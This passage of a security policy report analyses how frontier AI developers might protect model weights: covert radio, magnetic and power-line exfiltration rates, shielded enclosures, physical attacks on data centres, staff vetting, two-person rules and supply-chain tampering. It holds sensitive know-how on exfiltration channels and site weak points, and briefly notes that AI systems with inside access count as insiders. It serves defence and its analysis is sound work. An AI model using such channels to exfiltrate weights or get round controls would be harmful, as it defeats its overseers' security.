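The fastest route needs a transmitter pressed against a clean, flat piece of metal, so inspecting the equipment is a good defence against it. Some other routes need only software. *Mind The Gap* (2024), a survey of attacks on disconnected computers, describes malware that signals by changing the speed of the fans.

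The radio attack is the most worrying software-only attack. Its range was about 3 metres from a desktop computer in a metal case, so the receiver would probably have to be inside the building or against its wall. But if the thief first compressed the model to 1.15 bits per parameter, sending it through the concrete would take about four and a half months. A company that caps its network at 1 megabit per second should also close this route.

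The encryption key for the stored weights is a much easier target because it may be only 256 bits long, which even the magnetic route could send in about six seconds. Metal that stops radio waves lets very low-frequency magnetic fields through, so *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) slightly overstates the protection when it describes a properly built secure room as immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping. These magnetic fields fade quickly with distance, so the company should also keep outsiders well away from the walls.

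### Shielding a rack that needs power and cooling

Thiergart and colleagues want the racks that process the weights to be in shielded enclosures that meet the NSA's specification 94-106. MIRI reports that some enclosures designed to meet it weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold cut in power, at frequencies from 100 megahertz to 10 gigahertz.

A metal box shields best when it has no holes, but a box around an AI rack needs large ones. The rack can turn more than 100 kilowatts of electricity into heat, so it needs thick power cables and a strong flow of air or coolant. It also needs many optical fibres. Builders can cover the air vents with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, which lets air through but blocks radio waves.

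Power cables are harder to deal with because their filters have to let the normal supply through, and commercial filters for secure rooms typically also pass signals in the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that between 10 and 67 kilobits per second could escape along each cable, depending on the noise level. An eight-rack unit has 64 such cables, so the total could be 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second. The upper figure is more than four times the 1-megabit network cap. These are theoretical maximums, and the software attack in the table achieved only 1 kilobit per second. Still, a rack with an excellent metal box and ordinary filters may leak far more than you would expect from its 100-decibel rating.

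#### A cheaper design

MIRI argues that a company can use much less shielding if it accepts a slow leak. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the rate in bits per second, B is the bandwidth, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. The defender can weaken the signal with metal or add noise with a jammer. If the signal is 62 decibels weaker than the noise, a band 1 gigahertz wide carries less than 1 kilobit per second. At a total leak rate of 5 kilobits per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 50 years to leak out, or a little over seven years if the thief compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter.

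The proposed design puts eight racks in a sheet-metal enclosure, with at least two right-angle bends in the openings for cables, water and air. Jammers inside produce noise that an attacker can't predict. The defender knows the noise pattern, so its receivers can subtract the noise and listen for hidden transmitters. The coolant falls through open air in a plastic tank, which stops sound from travelling through the water. MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks.

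The estimate comes from a three-week study and leaves out the cost of guards and inspections. MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone trusts the design. The study also concerns international agreements on AI, in which inspectors watch a data centre's owner and the owner loses if they catch it cheating even once. A spy who has already stolen the weights may not care about getting caught. However, the developer has one advantage over those inspectors, because it controls its own hardware and wants the shielding to work.

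The main limitation is that a leak too slow to expose the weights could still reveal a key. A sensible compromise would be to put the key servers in fully shielded rooms and use cheaper enclosures for most of the accelerators. Hosts also receive the key when they load a model, so the company would have to limit which hosts load models and fully shield those too.

### Stopping a cluster from outside

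Shielding does not help against someone who wants to interrupt a training run. Power transformers and backup generators usually stand outside the building. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take years. In a short power cut, the company loses the work since its last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart, but losing a transformer could keep a cluster idle for months.

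*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the US consultancy Gladstone AI, reported that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The investigation relied heavily on interviews, and the published version understandably withholds the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check the estimate. It is better evidence that knowledgeable people are worried than of how long a particular site would be down.

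Cooling is another weak point. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a US think tank, notes that large facilities use up to 5 million gallons of water a day and that a cooling failure can destroy hardware. The water often comes from a small utility with few IT staff and outdated control systems. In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, forcing a switch to manual operation. Hackers linked to China spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The report does not connect either intrusion to a data-centre outage, but even a well-secured cluster could depend on a utility like these.

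The operational technology inside the data centre has similar weaknesses. An attacker could also manipulate a cluster's computing jobs to suddenly change a single site's power demand by more than 100 megawatts, which might cause failures elsewhere on the electricity grid.

#### Attacks in 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guard hit three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites hosted American military and intelligence work. So an AI developer could lose a rented cluster because of another customer in the same building.

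The American Security Project also reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have attacked generators and other outdoor equipment with homemade explosives. It considers Americans more likely than foreign agents to physically attack a data centre in the United States. It does not report how long the Amazon sites or the other targets were out of service, so it is hard to tell whether these attacks were a costly nuisance or caused months-long stoppages like the one Gladstone described. The public record is probably also incomplete, because operators do not have to report physical intrusions.

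#### Spare sites and extra copies

The American Security Project wants the US government to make AI data centres the country's seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would then coordinate their protection, publish minimum standards and collect incident reports. A permanent group of agencies would map how data centres depend on water and power and run joint exercises in which friendly attackers test the defences.

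It also calls for at least $500 billion of extra computing capacity by 2030, partly so that spare sites can take over when one fails, and for $2 billion of cyber and physical defences. The $2 billion figure is a weak basis for a budget because its cited source is a general guide to data centre costs.

The proposals suit government services that have to keep running, because if one site fails, another can serve the same users. A frontier training run is different because a full spare cluster would cost as much as the original. Extra sites also make theft easier, since each one that can take over needs a copy of the weights. The SL5 draft's rules against theft favour one large, isolated site, but several smaller sites would better withstand drone attacks and power cuts.

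A developer can reduce this conflict by storing encrypted checkpoints at a distant site and keeping the key somewhere else. If the cluster were attacked, the developer would then lose months of computing but still have the model. Spare electrical transformers and cooling parts would shorten the interruption without creating another copy of the weights for someone to steal.

### The case against intelligence-grade buildings

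#### Cost and delay

Fisher, who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, estimates that a secure area that meets ICD 705 costs several times as much as ordinary office space. For a training cluster, secure construction may add only a modest percentage to the total cost, because a single rack costs around $4 million. The added cost would be more noticeable in offices, because many researchers would need to work in secure rooms.

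Delay may be a bigger problem than cost. A January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence gives existing US secure facilities until the end of 2028 to meet ICD 705. Fisher says private firms have over ten thousand secure areas of various kinds, and that skilled labour and some parts are already expensive or slow to obtain. AI companies that build to the Task Force's timetable would therefore compete with defence contractors for the same builders and equipment.

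This is also a reason to decide early. IAPS points out that including security in the original design is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. A company that is pouring concrete could reasonably build continuous walls, protected conduits and space for larger filters now, and postpone the shielded enclosures until it knows whether it needs them.

#### Repairs

Hardware fails daily, so the escort rule for outside technicians takes up a lot of staff time. The SL5 draft also requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times, so 20 one-hour repairs a day would take 40 working hours, or five eight-hour shifts. A company with billions of dollars of equipment can afford this, although finding and vetting the staff may be difficult.

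Shielding causes more trouble during repairs. Opening an enclosure breaks the shield, so the company would have to shut down the racks inside or accept a leak until the technician finished. With eight racks in one enclosure, a single faulty part could interrupt hundreds of accelerators.

#### Rented sites

Many developers rent some of their computing, and a tenant can't easily alter the building. According to *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023), guidance from the UK government security agency NPSA, the operator is responsible for the security of the site and building under most arrangements. Customers should receive the security details under a confidentiality agreement when they invite bids. The bidding stage is the best time for a developer to ask for an SL5 hall, because it has much less bargaining power after it signs a contract.

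Power, cooling and fire suppression may also serve several tenants. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided to what extent Red Zones at different sites must separate these systems. A cooling pipe that passes through another tenant's hall could carry signals out of a shielded hall.

Theft gives landlords their own reason to improve security. AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, points out that a stolen server used to be worth thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, far less than an AI rack is today. Better locks and guards against thieves would also help against spies, but few landlords will pay for radio shielding that their other customers do not want.

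#### Companies that approve their own buildings

In the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a building meets the requirements. The company may have billions of dollars of accelerators sitting idle until the building is approved. Thiergart and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether such approval provides meaningful assurance.

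In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that, in government practice, an accrediting official and the site's security manager assess each room's risks together. A certified TEMPEST specialist then advises on how much radio shielding the room needs. The US Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) also aims to let agencies use each other's secure rooms, which gives them a reason to care whether the approvals are sound.

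An AI company could correct part of this problem without the government's help. Outside engineers can put a transmitter inside an enclosure and measure how much of the signal escapes, or trigger an alarm and time the guards' response. These tests make it hard for a company to overrate its own security. Judging whether the whole site could resist a state is harder, and a company would need someone with access to intelligence about what states can do.

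### A trial build

The most direct way to decide how much shielding a cluster needs would be to build one eight-rack unit, run real training jobs on it in an ordinary commercial hall, and try to extract data from it. Engineers would test the racks first without shielding, then in MIRI's cheaper enclosure, and finally in enclosures that meet the full NSA specification.

One team would try to recover a test key only by listening from the hall's outer wall, the site fence, the power supply and the cooling pipes. Another would control the software on the racks and send out as much data as it could. The organisers would publish the rates at which data leaked, along with the temperature of the chips, the computing time lost and the time each repair took.

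A guarded commercial hall would probably be enough for the accelerators if the listeners could not recover the key from the unshielded racks and the planted software sent data far more slowly than the network cap allows. If the listeners recovered the key but the software was still that slow, the company would need to shield every machine that handles keys. If most of the data leaked through the power cables, the company should buy better filters before heavier shielding.

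Operators need a different measure for disruption, namely how long the cluster would be down after losing each major piece of equipment. They can estimate much of this from delivery times for spare parts, and can check whether the backup systems work by switching equipment off during planned maintenance.

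## Personnel security: whether private vetting can stop a state's recruits

Walls and guards do little to prevent theft by an employee. A foreign intelligence service that recruits or coerces an employee can use that person's badge, passwords and knowledge of what is worth taking. Defense One (2026) reported that Frank Cilluffo, a former US homeland security official, told a hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies.

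Some people think companies can vet and monitor their staff well enough on their own. Others think companies need government clearances for staff, or should concentrate on limiting what any one employee can reach. For model weights, limiting access is the most dependable of these because it works even if nobody has identified the spy. Vetting matters most for the few people who control the weights, and a company probably can't vet them to an intelligence agency's standard without government help. Research secrets are harder to protect in any of these ways, since researchers have to know them to do their jobs.

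### Five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to give every position a sensitivity level (SenL) based on its access to the weights and to critical security systems. SenL-1 is for positions with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians, the people trusted to handle the weights.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
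| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Closer | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Closer still | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for sensitive acts |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of what the employee does on the most restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

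The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Over ten years, an ordinary employee has six scheduled rescreenings and a custodian has nine. The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose behaviour raises an alarm.

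The reporting rules may be more useful than the form. They give an honest employee a reason to mention a strange offer from abroad, and they let the company discipline someone who hides a contact, even if it can't prove espionage. A team from security, legal and human resources reviews the warning signs and can suspend a person's access.

In the March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues called this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances but left open whether it was strong enough. Their June update to the web edition includes new text on screening, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, which adds a formal government partnership as a second path. Government investigators would vet staff, decide who was suitable, and follow the government's own rules for reinvestigation. The Task Force expects this path to give the strongest assurance. Unlike the sensitivity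 levels, which a company can adopt on its own, it needs a willing government and perhaps a new law.

### What a private employer cannot find out

A government investigator can compare an applicant's answers with intelligence files that companies are not allowed to see. Lying on the government's SF-86 background form is a federal crime, whereas an applicant who lies on a company's version will usually lose only the job. Federal law also bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, which US intelligence agencies use despite doubts about their accuracy.

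In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) says that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. No law requires anyone to disclose such a payment, and accepting it is not in itself a crime. Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage.

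#### California and Illinois

US state privacy laws further restrict employers. Thiergart and colleagues list employee monitoring in California and Illinois as an open question, and most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer hires an outside investigator to produce a background report. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article in the US national security law journal Just Security, the employer must disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get the candidate's written permission, and let the candidate ask for a copy. Lyons argues that this in effect prevents counterintelligence checks, because the company should not show a possible spy what it has learned. That overstates the law, which regulates such reports but does not forbid them. But he is right that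 disclosure is a problem, since a foreign service could use the report to learn how the company tries to detect the service's recruits.

The California Privacy Rights Act gives employees of large companies rights over their personal data, including the right to ask what their employer has collected. California also voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company there can require a departing custodian to keep secrets but generally can't stop them from joining a rival. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or face scans, and lets people sue over violations. An Illinois data centre with fingerprint readers would need that consent from everyone who uses them.

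#### Why clearances are not a simple substitute

A company can't get security clearances for its staff just by applying. RAND explains that an applicant needs a sponsoring government agency and a job that requires access to classified information. Model weights are not generally classified, so most AI researchers would not qualify. Clearances are also generally open only to US citizens.

The U.S. government combines vetting with limits on access. The Department of Energy, for example, tells clearance holders that they also need a work-related reason to see a particular piece of information. Access limits are useful because vetting can miss a spy. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

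Having the government check names for the company might be more practical. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, Feith argues more broadly that counterintelligence has to follow important technology into private companies.

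Such a check would help most with people already known to US intelligence. The company would have to act on a recommendation without seeing the evidence for it, and a rejected employee would have trouble contesting the recommendation.

### A research staff from many countries

Roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to figures that Just Security cites from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Just Security also cites a survey that found that 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. A company that admitted only US citizens to sensitive work would lose many of its best people.

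In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those in the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and ended its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

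The order drew on an old rule. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Chip makers and defence contractors have dealt with this for decades through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see what. Just Security recommends them for AI companies and proposes three degrees of vetting:

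- Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge, also answer questions about travel, business and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards go through something close to a clearance investigation, with continuous checks afterwards.

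An AI company could not rely on logging who opens which file, as a chip maker can, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

Some cases would still need a licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay off the controlled work while it is pending. Chinese nationals have no exemption comparable to those for citizens of partner countries, and the government's policy is to deny them licences for military technical data. Just Security expects companies to exclude them from certain weapons-related tests but not from general use of the models.

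This is better than banning foreign staff, but it has two weaknesses. Export rules concern foreign nationals, but a state can also recruit an American, so the company should ask everyone in a given role the same questions. The questions also affect people unequally. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and calls her parents every week has continuing contacts in China that a colleague from Ohio probably doesn't have. If the company treats those calls as a warning sign, it may end up excluding people by origin, even though its policy never mentions origin.

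### Cases that reached court

#### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired software engineer Linwei Ding in May 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, a summary of the original indictment. Google's software for detecting data leaks missed the uploads because Ding had first copied the material into another format. At trial, prosecutors showed that he took more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about Google's AI chips, networking hardware and cluster software. They did not accuse him of taking model weights.

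In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. He was in China for almost five months, from late October 2022 to March 2023, and spent part of that time meeting investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, and he had remained a Google employee throughout.

The Wire China, which followed the trial, describes how Google found out. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December, and Ding, who was secretly in China, denied having another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. On 29 December Google received a tip that Ding had presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing. Its staff then went through his activity logs and found hundreds of uploads, the first made more than 19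 months earlier.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to a year less a day in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

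Better vetting at hiring would not have helped, because Ding's first recorded contact with a Chinese recruiter came in August 2020, after he was hired. Rescreening him later might have helped. On a 13-month schedule, Google would have checked him in August 2022, soon after the job offer, and again in September 2023, when he was running his own company. But he lied readily when an investigator questioned him, so an interview alone might have achieved little. Travel and login records would have been harder for him to explain away.

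#### Suits between companies

Other recent cases concern employees who moved to a competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in 2025, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through former xAI staff, including the engineer Xuechen Li. A judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and does not cover everything Li did.

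Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees on 10 July 2026 over secrets about consumer hardware (Law360, *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*). A month later, Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). These are only allegations, but they suggest that a company should look closely at what employees copy in their last weeks, when they have a motive to take information and still have access to it.

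An older case is closer to deliberate recruitment. In 2011 Sinovel, a state-backed Chinese wind-turbine maker, recruited an employee of its American supplier AMSC to hand over source code. Sinovel then stopped accepting and paying for AMSC's shipments. Lyons says AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and shrank from over 900 employees to under 300.

#### The people nobody caught

Ding advertised his Google knowledge on stage at a public event. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google took 19 months to find out how much he had taken. A trained recruit would presumably avoid starting a company or asking investors for money, so we can learn little from cases like this about how long a competent spy would go undetected. An average detection time from court records would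 probably be too short because it leaves out everyone who is still undetected.

The number of prosecutions is also a poor guide to how much economic espionage occurs. Lyons says the Justice Department brings 10 to 20 economic espionage cases a year while thousands of incidents occur, but he gives no source for the second figure. He offers a plausible explanation for why companies don't disclose thefts. They fear retaliation in the Chinese market and a fall in their share price, and accounting rules rarely require them to report a stolen secret because they can't estimate its value.

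Accusations can also be wrong. The Wire China notes that the China Initiative, a US government campaign against Chinese espionage that ended in 2022, included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. An estimate of the number of spies based on the number of suspects would have included those academics.

In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The most useful answer would be how many insider cases each company has confirmed, including those it never took to court, and how long each took to find.

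### The two-person rule

Thiergart and colleagues accept that private vetting will miss some people, so they want two authorised people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. The system can enforce this by giving each person only part of a secret, so neither can act alone.

The benefit depends on how many people hold this authority. Suppose each of n custodians has an independent probability p of working for an attacker. Then:

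P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each custodian has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, a group of 50 has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one compromised custodian and a 9 percent chance of containing at least two. For a group of ten, the figures are 10 percent and 0.4 percent. Reducing the group from 50 to ten therefore cuts the risk of having two or more compromised custodians by a factor of about 20.

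The SL5 draft could accidentally push companies the other way, because staff also need SenL-5 to enter a Red Zone, such as a research office, without an escort. A company might give SenL-5 to 500 people just so they could enter their offices. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of them were compromised would be 96 percent. The company should separate permission to enter a room from authority over the weights, and give that authority to as few people as it can.

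#### When the risks are not independent

A state chooses its recruits deliberately. Once it decides to attack a company, it may approach many employees, and its first recruit can tell it which colleagues are in debt or unhappy. It can also put pressure on several people in the same way. Lyons describes how the Chinese state coerces its nationals through legal duties, threats to their families and bans on leaving the country. A flaw in the company's vetting would also affect everyone it vetted.

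Suppose, for example, there is a 10 percent chance that a state targets the custodians. If it does, each has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and if it does not, none are. Each custodian's overall risk is still 1 percent.

| Custodians | How the risk arises | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Independently | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | Through a state campaign | 6.5% | 2.6% |
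| 50 | Independently | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | Through a state campaign | 9.9% | 9.7% |

In the group of 50, a campaign that compromises anyone will almost certainly compromise at least two people, so requiring a second person adds very little. The requirement still helps in the group of ten, though the chance of a compromised pair is about six times what it would be if people were compromised independently. The probabilities are invented, but in any model where a state recruits several people at once, a second person would add less protection than the assumption of independence implies.

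A two-person rule can fail even when the second person isn't a spy. In December 2023, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge on three days so that he seemed to be in the office. The employee said Ding had asked for this while he was travelling, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. A custodian who approves a friend's request without reading it weakens the rule in the same way.

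#### Choosing the pairs

NIST suggests rotating the people who share an approval, so that they have less opportunity to collude. But rotation can also pair two spies with each other. Fifty custodians can form 1,225 pairs, so if two of them are spies and a computer picks a random pair for each of ten operations a day, the spies will be paired about once every four months. If the company instead assigned permanent pairs at random, the chance that the spies were partners would be only 1 in 49, but a spy with an honest partner would have years to win them over.

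Rotation is probably the better choice if each approval covers only one small operation, because the spies then get only occasional opportunities. Custodians should not be able to choose their partners or swap shifts privately. The company can also pick the two people from different teams with different managers, which reduces favours between friends without sorting anyone by nationality.

Someone under threat also needs a safe way to report it. A custodian who believes that reporting will end his career or endanger his family may cooperate with the people threatening him. Lyons proposes legal protection and immigration benefits for people who come forward. A company can't grant those, but it can promise not to dismiss an employee for reporting an approach, and can move him to other work on full pay during the investigation.

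### Objections from the people being vetted

**Lost talent.** Just Security warns that researchers who expect suspicion in the United States may go elsewhere, and notes that China actively recruits them. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that excluding a scientist from government research grants on security grounds can push that person towards a hostile state's money. The usual reply, that strict vetting affects only a few jobs, holds only if the company keeps that number small, and foreign-contact reporting already begins at SenL-3. No company has published how many candidates turned down a job because of vetting.

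**Discrimination.** Even a fairly accurate screening process will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees work for a foreign state, and the company's checks catch 80 percent of spies and wrongly flag 2 percent of everyone else. The checks would flag one or two spies and about 40 innocent people. If they rely heavily on foreign ties, most of those 40 will be immigrants. The company can reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to investigate, limiting the employee's access only temporarily, and letting the employee respond. It should also track who gets flagged, or it won't notice if the process is biased.

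**Surveillance.** Employees may reasonably object to an employer tracking their travel, finances and friendships. The SL5 draft applies its most intensive monitoring to what custodians do inside restricted systems, which is easier to justify than watching their private lives. It is probably also more useful, since Ding, for example, made his uploads on a company laptop. The foreign-contact and travel rules still cover private life, so a company should tell employees in advance what data it collects, who reads it and when it will be deleted.

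**Deterring whistleblowers.** A security team that reads staff messages and records outside contacts can also find out who is talking to a regulator or a journalist. US trade-secret law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may have no crime to report. The company could let staff contact named regulators without notifying the security team, and have someone outside management review any investigation of an employee who has raised a safety concern. A spy could use this channel to pass on information, but the amount would be small compared with the model weights.

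### Limiting what a recruit can reach

Access limits would reduce the harm from every kind of recruit, including those a government investigator would also miss. If no employee can copy the weights alone and the network lets data out only slowly, a spy in an ordinary research job has little chance of taking a whole model. But a recruit who administers those limits, and can raise the bandwidth cap or approve new code, may be as dangerous as a custodian. The company should vet administrators to the same standard as custodians and require two of them for any change.

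The same approach is useful against AI systems with inside access. The SL5 draft counts them as insiders but leaves specific measures to later versions.

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because, as RAND points out, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Ding copied much of what he took from Google's internal website, which he was allowed to read. Google could have given each engineer access to less of that material, but engineers would then have had to ask permission to read documents they needed. Vetting and monitoring therefore matter more for secrets than for weights, even though these measures are less reliable.

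A company could test whether employees report recruitment attempts and whether its security team detects insider theft. With the agreement of its staff, it could hire former intelligence officers to approach employees with realistic offers of paid consulting, then count how many people report the approach and how quickly. It could also ask a few trusted employees to copy harmless marked documents out of the network over several months, and record how long the security team takes to notice.

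If custodians reported the offers no more often than other employees did, the extra interviews and paperwork would be hard to justify. If the security team took months to notice the copying, the company should improve its monitoring before it spends more on background checks. Neither exercise could ethically simulate a threat to someone's family, so good results would be better evidence of resistance to bribery than to coercion.

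## Supply-chain security: whether operators can trust what they did not build

A company can vet its own staff, but not everyone who handled its servers before they arrived. An accelerator passes through companies in several countries, and the software and data used to train a model come from thousands of strangers. Operators have three broad strategies: buy only from trusted sources, inspect what arrives, or design the cluster so that a compromised part can do little harm.

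Limiting the harm a compromised part can do is the most dependable strategy for accelerators, because one manufacturer makes nearly all the leading chips and no practical inspection can show that a modern chip is uncompromised. Trusted sourcing is more realistic for power and network equipment, where buyers have more choice. Inspection is most useful for the few devices that guard the cluster's boundary. All three strategies work poorly against poisoned training data.

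### From chip design to repair

| Step | Main companies | What someone there could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, with design software mostly from three suppliers | Every chip of that model |
| Fabrication | TSMC, for all four designers | Every chip, or one batch |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Every memory stack, or one batch |
| Packaging of chip and memory | TSMC and a few contractors | One batch |
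| Board and server assembly | A handful of mostly Taiwanese firms, such as Foxconn and Quanta | One production run, or chosen machines |
| Firmware | Chip makers, server makers and a few specialist firms | Every machine that takes the update |
| Shipping | Freight companies, warehouses and customs | A few chosen machines |
| Repair | Server makers, outside technicians and parts dealers | A few machines, after the buyer has tested the originals |

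Tampering early in this chain affects more hardware and is harder to see than tampering late. A change to the design puts the same flaw in every chip, so examining any one chip could expose it, but the examiner would have to find a few altered transistors among billions. Someone who intercepts a delivery can only make cruder changes, such as adding a component to a board. A good technician might spot the extra component, but would have to open the right server to see it.

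Tampering early in the supply chain is also riskier for the attacker. A backdoor in every accelerator would reach thousands of customers, any of whom might find it, and discovery could ruin the manufacturer. A state with access to a freight warehouse can tamper with only its target's machines.

### Documented tampering and unproven claims

States have tampered with equipment on its way to customers. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe agency staff intercepting network equipment in transit, installing implants and sending it on. Cisco responded by offering to ship equipment for sensitive customers to decoy addresses. The CIA and West German intelligence went further and secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments for decades.

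In September 2024, pagers that Israel had packed with explosives blew up across Lebanon. Hezbollah had bought the pagers, which carried a Taiwanese brand name. The brand's owner said another company had made them under licence, so a buyer could not have identified the manufacturer from the brand name alone.

Criminals also get fake equipment past buyers. Onur Aksoy, a Florida dealer, sold counterfeit Cisco devices that ended up in US military systems, and a court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison in 2024. He did it for money, but a spy could get equipment into sensitive systems the same way.

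Other well-known stories have much weaker support. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny spy chips on Supermicro server boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Bloomberg stood by its reporting. In 2025 the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator but published no evidence, and Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors. The same year, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that US experts had found undocumented radios in Chinese power inverters. Nobody has published the experts' findings in a form that others can check.

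The unproven stories could be true, since a government that found an implant might well keep it secret, but they are poor evidence of how often tampering happens. The documented cases show what states can do, though none involves an accelerator in an AI cluster.

### Buying from trusted places

Thiergart and colleagues want a company to keep an inventory of its suppliers, ranked by how critical each one is, and to assess them continuously against the same baseline. The company should buy from lists of qualified manufacturers, use its contracts to pass the security requirements on to subcontractors, and look into its suppliers' suppliers as far as the fourth or fifth party.

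These rules work for a company that can switch suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers of AI hardware have little such leverage. For example, the SL5 draft would assign sensitivity levels to outside developers who work on critical components. An AI company could put that in a contract for a custom network switch, but TSMC seems very unlikely to let its customers' customers vet its engineers. A very large buyer may get a few concessions from Nvidia. Google avoids Nvidia by designing its own chips, but it still depends on TSMC.

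The draft calls for a diverse supply base only "where feasible", and for other precautions where it isn't. It also suggests the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for some components, although a private company can use it only as a government contractor. A company could commission a replacement for a small part it can't trust, and keep the source code, build scripts and tests. This is realistic for a controller's firmware but not for an accelerator.

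#### When a second supplier makes things worse

Diversity protects secrets only if an attacker has to defeat every supplier's product. This is the case with two encryptors in a row.

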